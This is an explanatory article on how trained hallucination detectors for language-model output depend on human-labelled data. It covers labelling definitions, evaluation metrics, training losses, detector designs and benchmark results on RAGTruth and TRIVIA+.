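# Trained hallucination detectors and their dependence on human-labelled data

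## What counts as a hallucination, and how is a detector scored?

A hallucination is text from a language model that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. Language models write errors as fluently as correct sentences, so readers cannot easily spot errors from the style. A hallucination detector is a model that reads the generated text, usually together with the source, and flags the parts that look hallucinated. Developers train many detectors on examples that people have labelled "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated", adjusting the detector until its output matches the labels. The meaning of a label depends on the annotators' definition of hallucination, and researchers do not all use the same one.

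### Faithfulness and factuality

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Summarization researchers then used it for statements that the summarized document did not support. As models became more capable, people also began using it for false statements about the world.

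These uses rest on two different properties. A text is faithful if its source supports it, whether or not it is true, and factual if it is true of the world. A sentence can have one property without the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, so a summary that dates the election to 2016 is correct about the year but unfaithful. The BBC journalist's own summary also added the year. A statement can also be faithful but false. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, told their annotators to accept a statement that the article supports even if well-known information clearly contradicts it.

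Some researchers reserve the word "hallucination" for one sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it in the factual sense, for "plausible yet incorrect statements". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue against this. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and treat factuality as a separate problem. Suppose a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. Under their definition, a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, although Paris is right. A model that names the Tokyo games as the latest because its training data ends in 2023 is out of date but has not hallucinated. Their argument is partly practical, since judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which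 can be hard to define and sometimes controversial.

Liu and colleagues try to fit all of this into one scheme. An evaluator must state what counts as the truth, what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. The scheme has a third value, "unknown", for claims that the evaluator cannot settle, and these are not automatically hallucinations. Chen and colleagues, however, count a claim as unfaithful if the article neither confirms nor refutes it. So the two definitions can give the same sentence different labels even when they use the same source.

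The choice between faithfulness and factuality affects a fair number of labels. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used dataset of nearly 18,000 hand-checked model responses from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system gives the model documents or data to answer from. Niu and colleagues label by faithfulness, but they also flag unsupported words that may be true, such as a local officer's name missing from the source. They flagged 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated passages (13.5%), and about 29% of those in answers to questions. A developer who cared only about factuality would want to recheck those labels. The two definitions mostly coincided in the older summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, where more than 90% of the information that models had added to the article was wrong.

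### One labelled record

Niu and colleagues print a RAGTruth record in which a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound and the model has three retrieved passages to answer from.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Source passage | For good pictures, 3D ultrasounds are "best performed between 20 and 32 weeks"; it adds that "the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks" |
| Response | Advises booking a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures |
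| Marked span | "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" |
| Type of error | Evident Conflict |
| Annotator's reason | The source gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures |

A span is a marked stretch of words inside a response. The annotator is right on a close reading, because the model attached the wider range of weeks to the phrase "best pictures". But the passage recommends 20 to 32 weeks for a 3D scan and gives good pictures as the reason, so another reader might accept "for the best pictures" as a loose paraphrase and mark nothing. A patient who followed the response would still book within the recommended period.

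The type of error is also debatable. RAGTruth has four types. An evident conflict directly contradicts the source, as when a restaurant's data show that it takes no reservations and the model writes that it does. A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, as when "disparaging" in a description of trademark law becomes "disqualified". The other two types are evident and subtle additions that the source does not support. Saying that a restaurant delivers when its data list only takeout is an evident addition, and describing a recipe's onions as cooked is a subtle one. The ultrasound answer could be classed as a subtle conflict, since its numbers appear in the source and only their application is wrong. Such disagreements are common enough to affect everything that depends on the labels.

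### From a span to a whole response

Annotators can label a whole response, a sentence, a claim (one checkable statement) or a span of words. A response gets a single yes or no for whether it contains a hallucination. Span labels are the most exact because they show which words are hallucinated.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows what a coarser label loses. According to the source, the Battle of Gettysburg was fought on July 1–3, 1863, in and around the Pennsylvania town, and had the most casualties of the war. The model's answer has three sentences. The first gives the dates and the third calls the battle a turning point, both of which the source supports. The second gives the place correctly but adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a number that isn't in the source. Claim-level labels separate the supported place from the unsupported number, while sentence-level labelling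 marks the whole second sentence "Not Mentioned".

An answer usually counts as unfaithful if any part of it is unfaithful. Chen and colleagues give the whole answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received, and Niu and colleagues treat a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span. This rule suits users who need to rely on every part of an answer, but it puts a response with one doubtful phrase in the same class as a wholly invented one.

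Under this rule, longer responses are more likely to count as hallucinated. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an error, 23% of five-sentence responses and 64% of twenty-sentence responses would be hallucinated. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data, with the hallucination rate for Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth responses rising from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. The rule probably does not account for all of that rise. RAGTruth's descriptions of businesses, which models wrote from structured data, are longer on average than its answers to questions, and they also contain hallucinations far more often (68.6% of responses against 29.1%).

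One alternative is to score a response by the share of its claims that are correct. The same 2026 study scores long encyclopedic answers this way, giving each a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 responses, of which 200 are labelled hallucinated. It flags 250 responses, and 150 of those flags are correct. The other 100 are false alarms. The detector misses 50 hallucinations and correctly passes the other 700 responses.

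Precision is the share of flags that are right: 150 / 250 = 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags: 150 / 200 = 0.75. A developer can usually raise one at the expense of the other by making the detector more or less cautious, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67

Accuracy is the share of all responses that the detector classifies correctly, here (150 + 700) / 1,000 = 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags (0.75) and the share of the remaining responses that it does not flag (700 / 800 = 0.875), which is 0.81.

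It helps to set these numbers beside two useless detectors on the same 1,000 responses.

| Measure | Detector in the example | Flags nothing | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | undefined | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A detector that never flags anything still gets a respectable accuracy, because most responses contain no hallucinations. Balanced accuracy gives 0.50 to that detector and to one that flags everything, which is equally useless, however rare hallucinations are. F1 does not count the 700 responses that the detector correctly let pass, and it depends on the share of hallucinations in the test set. On RAGTruth as a whole, where 43.1% of responses are hallucinated, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.60.

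The choice of measure can therefore change how good a detector looks. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model as a detector and obtained almost the same F1 on RAGTruth's question answers (0.671) as on their own dataset, TRIVIA+ (0.663), but its accuracy was 0.874 on RAGTruth and 0.727 on TRIVIA+. Most of the accuracy gap arises because hallucinations were less common in the RAGTruth test set. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 18% of its answers were hallucinated, against 35% in TRIVIA+.

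All five measures need a yes or no for each response. Many detectors produce a score instead, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a response is flagged. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set itself, and they acknowledge that this may make the F1 values optimistic. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen response without hallucinations, with ties counting half. If two hallucinated responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and three responses without hallucinations score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the hallucinated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

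A detector may achieve a good AUROC because it tracks response length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* finds that the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a RAGTruth response helps to predict whether it is hallucinated. Among responses of similar length, the token count has almost no predictive value, with an average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57.

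For span labels, Niu and colleagues compute precision, recall and F1 over characters. In the ultrasound record, the annotator marked a span of 58 characters, counting spaces. A detector that marked only "between 20 and 32 weeks" would cover 23 of them and nothing outside the span, for a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. Its recall and F1 would be low even though it found the error, because the annotator marked a longer span.

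Comparing detectors across papers is even harder because the papers report different metrics. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) collects published results for dozens of detectors, some given as AUROC and others as F1 or accuracy.

### Agreement between annotators

Every measure so far takes the labels as correct. One way to test that assumption is to have two people label the same responses independently and see how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who labelled at random would agree on some responses by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

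κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the agreement that the annotators reached and Pe is the agreement to expect from chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each flag 20% of responses and agree on 88% of all responses. By chance, they would both flag 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of responses and both pass 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%, so the chance agreement, Pe, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625, or about 0.63. It is much lower than 88% because the annotators agree less often on which responses contain hallucinations. Out of 100 responses, both flag 14, and each flags another 6 that the other passes, so they agree on just over half of the 26 responses that at least one of them flagged.

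Kappa depends on the definition of chance agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, the simplest of which assumes that each annotator labels by tossing a fair coin. Pe is then 0.50, and the same two annotators have a kappa of 0.76. Studies with more than two annotators often report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for chance agreement.

### Where labels enter

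Developers train a detector on one set of labelled examples and score it against another. If the ultrasound record is in the training set, the detector learns to flag loose paraphrases of that kind. If it is in the test set, a detector that doesn't flag the answer is counted as missing a hallucination, which lowers its recall, even if most readers wouldn't call the answer a hallucination. Chen and colleagues test these effects separately, by scoring detectors against deliberately corrupted test labels in some runs and corrupting only the training labels in others.

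## How does a classifier learn to flag hallucinated text?

Training fits a detector's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to labelled examples. For each example, the detector computes a score, a loss function measures how far the score is from the label, and an optimizer changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Alansari and Luqman list this approach as one of five families of detection methods and describe it as accurate but dependent on high-quality annotated data.

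Most trained detectors follow one of four designs. An encoder classifies the text as a whole, a token tagger scores each word, a fine-tuned language model writes out the errors, and a probe reads a language model's internal activations.

### Encoders descended from entailment models

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. A summary is faithful if its source entails it, so an entailment model can in principle check summaries. The existing training data was poorly suited to this because it paired single sentences, but a summary sentence may combine several source sentences, or use a name where the source has only a pronoun. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, found that a model trained on ordinary entailment data did barely better than guessing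 when checking summaries.

Kryściński and colleagues' detector, FactCC, compares each summary sentence with the whole source document. It uses BERT, an encoder that turns a text into one vector per token, each depending on the whole input. BERT takes the document and the sentence as a single input with a marker token at the front, and one extra layer uses the marker's vector to classify the sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the document. Training needs one label for each pair of document and sentence. Kryściński and colleagues considered human labels too expensive at the scale needed for training, so they made training examples by rule, for instance by swapping names or negating sentences. They labelled only the 1,434 development and test examples by hand.

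A version that needs less training leaves the entailment models unchanged. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) run two of these models over the text in 320-token windows, add simple measures such as word overlap, and train only a small classifier on the results. The labels then affect only a few weights, but the detector misses inconsistencies that cross a window boundary.

### The loss for one response

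Let y be the label, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for not hallucinated, and let p be the detector's estimate of the probability that the text is hallucinated. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If p is 0.9 and the label is 1, the loss is 0.11. If the label is 0, it is 2.30.

The detector gets p by squashing a raw score z into the range from 0 to 1, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For any parameter θ, the gradient of the loss is then

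∂L/∂θ = (p − y) × ∂z/∂θ

and the optimizer moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. The label appears only in the factor (p − y), which multiplies the gradient of every parameter in the model.

Suppose a response is hallucinated and p is 0.9. With the right label, the factor is −0.1, and the update raises the score slightly. With the wrong label, the factor is +0.9, so the update lowers the score and is nine times as large. One wrong label therefore cancels the effect of nine right ones on similar responses. The loss doesn't distinguish an annotator's mistake from the detector's, and the update is largest when the detector is confident and correct but the label is wrong.

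Over many similar examples, the updates balance when p equals the share that annotators labelled hallucinated. If they flagged 70% of loose paraphrases like the one in the ultrasound answer, the best p for such a paraphrase is 0.7, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will flag all of them.

### Taggers that score every token

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained an encoder on RAGTruth to score each token of an answer. The input is the retrieved passages, the question and the answer, joined into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. The tagger needs span labels: every answer token inside a marked span gets a 1 and every other answer token a 0. Tokens in the passages and the question help the encoder to interpret the answer, but they have no labels and don't count in the loss. For an answer of T tokens, the average loss is

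L = −(1/T) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Each token now has its own factor (pᵢ − yᵢ), so each token's label can be wrong separately. Kovács and Recski print a RAGTruth record about quartiles in which the source says that the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% or highest 25% of the data. The response says "the highest 75%", and the annotator marked "highest 75%" as a conflict. The response also wrongly calls the median "the middle value of the lower half", whereas the source says that it divides the data into a lower and an upper half. The printed annotation does not mark that phrase. The invented scores below show the effect on a half-trained tagger.

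| Token | Score p | Label in the record | p − y | p − y with every error marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "75" in "highest 75%" | 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| "lower" in "the lower half" | 0.70 | 0 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| "data" | 0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The tagger correctly scored "lower" as a likely error, but training pushes that score down because the annotator missed it. A detector trained on whole responses would be unaffected, because the response gets the same label whether the annotator found one error or two.

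### From scores to spans

Kovács and Recski join consecutive tokens that score above 0.5 into a span. For example, if "highest", "75" and "%" score 0.71, 0.93 and 0.88, the output is the single span "highest 75%". If "75" scored only 0.45, the output would be two separate spans, "highest" and "%".

Some detectors therefore take neighbouring labels into account. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) uses a conditional random field, an output layer that scores the sequence of labels as a whole, and found that it worked better than scoring tokens separately. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) smooths the scores after training by treating a change of label between neighbours as unlikely. At the strength it uses for tokens, a score of 0.45 between neighbours at 0.71 and 0.88 would rise to about 0.93 if those three tokens were the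 whole text. Smoothing that strong can also erase short spans: with long runs of low-scoring tokens on both sides, all three tokens of "highest 75%" would end up below 0.05. *CORTEX* evaluates how well the scores rank tokens, which doesn't require a cut-off, but a developer displaying short spans would probably need weaker smoothing.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is only a convention. Developers often hold back some labelled examples as validation data, try many thresholds on them and keep the best. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, set aside 1,000 RAGTruth examples and picked the threshold with the highest F1. Goswami and Kurra required precision of at least 0.70 and then maximized F1, which gave them thresholds between 0.38 and 0.42 for their three tasks. A minimum precision suits a product in which false alarms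 are a serious problem.

Wrong labels can also distort the choice of threshold. Suppose five validation responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and those at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 are hallucinated. The best threshold is 0.5, with an F1 of 0.86. If the annotator missed the hallucination at 0.5, the best threshold would appear to be 0.7, with a perfect F1, and the finished detector would miss similar hallucinations. Real validation sets are much larger, so a single label matters less, but a mistake that annotators make consistently would shift the threshold in the same way.

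### Rare hallucinations and class weights

Hallucinated tokens are much rarer than hallucinated responses. About three in ten of RAGTruth's answers to questions contain a hallucination, but only 5.6% of tokens (673 of 11,914) are hallucinated in a test set that *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) draws from those answers. A tagger could get a fairly low loss on such data by giving every token a score of 0.056, but it would never flag anything at a threshold of 0.5.

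The standard remedy is to multiply the loss on hallucinated tokens by a weight. Furumai and colleagues set this weight to the ratio of faithful to hallucinated tokens in the training set. With the counts above, the weight would be 11,241 / 673 = 16.7, which gives the two classes equal total weight.

The weight also multiplies the effect of labelling mistakes. If an annotator wrongly marks a harmless token that scores 0.1, the factor (p − y) is −0.9 without the weight and about −15 with it. An annotator who marks a whole clause when one word is wrong adds several such tokens. Weighting also stops the scores from being probabilities, which is another reason to set the threshold on validation data. A token with a true 20% chance of being hallucinated would ideally score 0.81.

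Developers can instead change how often the detector sees each class. Yamada and Arase trained an encoder to predict hidden pieces of the response from the source, and treated low confidence as a sign of hallucination. They hid hallucinated pieces more often than random selection would have, so 27% of the training pieces were hallucinated, even though hallucinations made up only 5.9% of the characters.

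### Language models that write out the errors

A language model can also learn to write its verdict as text. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to find the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth, and Kovács, He and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-2B for a similar task (*Beyond Document Grounding*, 2026). The input is a prompt containing instructions, the source and the response. The target output is a structured list that quotes each hallucinated span and gives its type, or an empty list if there are none. A program then searches the response to locate each quoted string, which fails if the model has not copied the words exactly.

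The loss is the one that language models are ordinarily trained with. If the target text has tokens u₁, u₂ and so on, and q is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

L = −Σ log q(uₜ | prompt, u₁ … uₜ₋₁)

The gradient is again the model's probability minus the target, now for every token in the vocabulary. When an annotator misses a span, the target text changes. If the annotator overlooked the only error in a response, the target is an empty list, and training makes the model more likely to close the list where it should have started quoting.

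A language model that writes out a list of hallucinated spans can also include explanations and error types, which a basic tagger doesn't provide. Kovács and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on the same data, and the language model did better on every source, with an overall span F1 of 0.69 against the tagger's 0.64. But it was also more than six times as large and could read inputs four times as long, so the gap isn't due to the output format alone. The tagger takes less compute to run. It also gives each token a score, so developers can adjust the threshold for flagging text. With a written list, they can do this only by using the probabilities of the written tokens.

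### Reinforcement learning from human spans

Fine-tuning on a target text trains a model to reproduce that text token by token. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, wanted a detector that first reasons about the response, but RAGTruth has no human-written reasoning to copy. They found that written reasoning helped a lot when a model not yet trained for the task answered many times and they kept the best answer, but little or not at all on a single try. Their method, RL4HS, uses reinforcement learning to make the good answers more likely.

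For each training example the model writes a group of answers, each with some reasoning and a list of spans. Each answer gets a reward R, which is its span F1 against the human annotation, or 1 if both lists are empty. In the ultrasound record, marking only "between 20 and 32 weeks" would earn 0.57. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

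A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage A more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The human-labelled spans affect the parameters only through the reward R, and no label marks which reasoning step was wrong.

Su and colleagues found that this reward encourages models to report nothing. On a response without hallucinations, an empty list earns 1 and any span earns 0. On a hallucinated response, an empty list and a span in the wrong place both earn 0. A model with low confidence about where the error is therefore loses little reward by returning an empty list, and recall fell during training. Lowering the reward for correct empty lists doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. If three answers to a clean response earn 1 and a fourth earns 0, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73,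 and they stay the same if the three earn 0.5 instead. Su and colleagues instead halve the advantages on clean responses, which raised average recall from 47.3% to 51.2% but lowered precision by two points.

The benefit may depend on the model. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on a different 4-billion-parameter model. Recall was again higher with the halved advantages, but F1 was almost the same (60.4 against 60.2).

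A reward based on F1 also makes the detector sensitive to exactly where the annotator began and ended a span. Dong and colleagues point out that for a span of a few words, a one-token error can cut the reward sharply. In their method, a second model gives the detector hints and lets it try again. The attempts stop once the reward exceeds a set level, such as 0.6, so that the detector does not fit noise in the annotations. The ultrasound answer, which scored 0.57, would fall just short of that level. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) rewards only a correct yes or no instead of spans, because the small model that writes its training examples cannot reliably mark its own errors.

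It is less clear that the reasoning improves along with the spans. Su and colleagues give an example of their detector correctly flagging "catering services", which a restaurant's data don't list, and describe its reasoning as a systematic check. The printed reasoning does compare the phrase with the data, but it also includes speculation about typographical errors. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues found that wrong predictions by such detectors are strongly associated with reasoning that doesn't refer to evidence in the source.

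### Probes on hidden states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors while the language model itself usually stays unchanged. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the squashing function from before. The gradient for the weights is (p − y)h, so each wrong label moves them along that example's own hidden state.

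Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use one label per response. They run the source, question and response through a language model and average the hidden states of the response tokens at a middle layer. Each average has 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, enough for a probe to memorize much of a training set of 15,090 responses, including any wrong labels. AUROC was 0.09 to 0.20 higher on the training data than on the test data. Compressing each average to 512 numbers reduced the gap to about 0.01.

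Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead score every token, so that a system can flag errors while the model is still writing. Their probes target factuality, and a language model with web search supplied the labels. It marked names, dates and similar items as supported or not, and often marked more than the actual error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, but the ordinary token loss would also train the probe to flag "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore add a second term:

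L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest p in span s)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from above, and the weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a marked item and 1 elsewhere. The second term is small as long as at least one token in each hallucinated span scores high and no token in a supported span does. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each span. This makes it less dependent on where the span begins and ends.

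### What each design demands

Labels on whole responses are enough to train an encoder that gives one verdict per response, or a probe on averaged hidden states. Taggers and models that write out the hallucinated spans need training data with those spans marked, which takes more work to produce. An annotator labelling a whole response can stop at the first clear error, but one marking spans has to find every error and decide where each begins and ends.

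Developers can convert span labels into response labels without further annotation, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with RAGTruth. Converting coarser labels into span labels requires guessing which words are wrong. Furumai and colleagues also used a dataset that labels only whole sentences, and they marked every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In the Gettysburg answer, this rule would train a tagger to flag the battle's correct location as an error.

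Probes also need access to a model's hidden states. A probe's weights fit one layer of one model, and when Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran the model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Most earlier probes read the hidden states of the model that wrote the response, so they can't be used with commercial models that don't expose them. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this problem by running the finished text through a separate open model, as do Furumai and colleagues. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes also worked on text from other models, with an AUC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the probed model's own text.

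Labels are easier to reuse for a new model than a probe's weights are. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for one model on labelled responses from another and lost at most 0.02 AUC. Rathmayr and colleagues needed less than an hour of computing to fit a probe to a new model with the existing RAGTruth labels. But in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested probes on trivia, school mathematics and medical questions, and report that reliable transfer between very different datasets remains difficult. A developer moving to a new field may therefore have to pay for new labels.

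## How accurate are trained detectors on human-labelled text?

The best-known argument for training on human labels comes from RAGTruth. In 2024, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on most of the dataset and tested it on 2,700 held-out responses. It reached an F1 of 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, which was given only a written prompt. Researchers call a general model used this way an LLM judge.

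GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the hallucinated responses, but its precision was only 46.9%, against 76.9% for the fine-tuned model. On the business descriptions, it had 100% recall and 64.3% precision, and the published figures imply that it flagged all or nearly all 900. The fine-tuned model had probably learned what RAGTruth's annotators counted as a hallucination, which is hard to convey in a prompt. It was also better at locating errors, with a character-level span F1 of 52.7% against GPT-4-turbo's 28.3%, though it found subtle errors less often than evident ones.

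A detector that makes this many mistakes can still be useful. Niu and colleagues used theirs to choose between a Llama-2-7B response and a Mistral-7B response to each of 450 prompts. When they chose at random, 52.4% of the selected responses contained hallucinations. When they accepted only responses in which the detector flagged no spans, the share fell to 19.3%, but neither response qualified for 122 of the prompts.

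### Retraining and newer detectors

A single training run may score well by chance. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model five times, changing only the random seed. Four runs had F1 scores of 77.5, 78.6, 79.3 and 79.6, with a mean of 78.75 and a standard deviation of 0.93. The fifth scored 41.4. They count it as a failed run but did not find the cause. The four successful runs closely match the 2024 result, even though their training used fewer computing resources (small adapter layers on a compressed model).

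They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version five times. One of these runs also failed, and the other four averaged 74.83. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two sizes is −5.5 to 13.4 points, so the experiment does not show that the larger model is better. The interval is wide mainly because the smaller model's scores varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, calculated from the published interval.

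Differences of a point or two between detectors therefore mean little when each score comes from one run. In July 2026, Kovács and colleagues reported an F1 of 81.8 on the same test set for their 2-billion-parameter model. This is about three standard deviations above the Llama average, so it is probably a real gain. They also list 83.9 for RAG-HAT, an 8-billion-parameter model, and 79.2 for the larger 2025 LettuceDetect tagger, which is within the range of the repeated Llama runs. Still, the best scores are only three to five points above the original result, and the highest dates from 2024.

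The best of the five Llama-2-13B runs, with an F1 of 79.6, flagged 916 of the 2,700 responses. Annotators had marked hallucinations in 740 of those and none in the other 176, so about one flag in five was wrong. The detector also missed 203 hallucinated responses, about a fifth of all the responses in which annotators had marked hallucinations.

Finding the exact hallucinated words is much harder. Kovács and colleagues' model has a span F1 of only 0.574 on RAGTruth, with a recall of 0.548. Some of its apparent false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that re-annotating 408 test examples raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

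### One score for three tasks

RAGTruth's overall F1 pools three tasks on which detectors perform very differently. Niu and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 88.1 on business descriptions, 68.2 on answers to questions and 59.1 on summaries. The plain average of the three is 71.8, seven points below the pooled 78.7. Some papers, including *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), report this kind of average, so two papers can give quite different scores for the same detector on the same responses.

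Pooling the tasks also lets a detector raise its score by recognizing which task a text comes from. The published figures imply that about 64% of the business descriptions in the test set are hallucinated, against 23% of the summaries and 18% of the answers. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else would have an F1 of about 0.63, the same as GPT-4-turbo.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on Llama-2-7B's responses and found an AUROC of 0.71. On the same data, ReDeEP, a well-known detector that uses a model's attention and internal activations, scored 0.73 to 0.75, and a trained probe called SAPLMA scored 0.70. Within single tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, which is worse than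 guessing. The business prompts contain structured data, and a simple probe could recognize them perfectly from the model's activations, so a detector that uses activations can easily learn this shortcut.

Niu and colleagues reported results for each task separately, so Dubanowska and colleagues do not blame the dataset. The shortcut alone can't explain the fine-tuned Llama model's result, because the model beat the prompted models within every task.

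### TRIVIA+

RAGTruth's sources are short, and the models that wrote its responses date from 2023. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ partly to test detectors on longer sources. It contains 3,224 answers to questions from five existing datasets, which cover trivia, web searches, Wikipedia, COVID-19 papers and reasoning over paragraphs. The answers come from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model that Chen and colleagues cannot name for legal reasons. The median source has 2,800 characters, about as many as the longest source in RAGTruth's question-answering part. The longest source in TRIVIA+ has 94,000.

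To get more hallucinations for the same annotation effort, Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. As a result, 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are unfaithful. This share does not estimate how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use, and it varies by model, from 18% for the commercial model to 43% for Mixtral.

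They compared a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a judge.

| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth answers | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.671 |
| RAGTruth answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.482 | 0.856 | 0.617 |
| TRIVIA+ | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.581 | 0.772 | 0.663 |
| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.601 | 0.821 | 0.694 |

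The fine-tuned model scores higher on RAGTruth and the judge scores higher on TRIVIA+, but the TRIVIA+ test set has only 645 answers, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. The comparison is also uneven. The fine-tuned model had the advantage of a threshold chosen on the test set, whereas the judge gave only a yes or no. But the fine-tuned model is small, and it had fewer than half as many training examples for TRIVIA+ as for RAGTruth. The same kind of fine-tuned model scored 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset of injected hallucinations, so the method can work very well when the errors are easy to separate.

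The judges have improved more than the trained detectors. On RAGTruth's answers, GPT-4-turbo had a precision of 0.33 in Niu and colleagues' test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.48 with only slightly lower recall. The fine-tuned models scored 0.68 in 2024 and 0.67 in 2026. Chen and colleagues attribute the judges' improvement to better language models and a carefully written prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so a current judge might well close the remaining gap on RAGTruth.

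### Longer sources

Both detectors did worse on TRIVIA+ when the source was long.

| Source length in characters | F1, fine-tuned Mistral-7B | F1, judge | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.725 | 0.712 | 40.0% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.702 | 0.722 | 36.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.504 | 0.621 | 27.8% |

Part of this fall occurs because F1 drops when hallucinations are rarer, as they are among the answers with long sources. If each detector had kept its overall recall and false-alarm rate at every length, the drop in the hallucination rate from 40% to 28% would have lowered its F1 by about 0.09. This accounts for all of the judge's fall but less than half of the fine-tuned model's.

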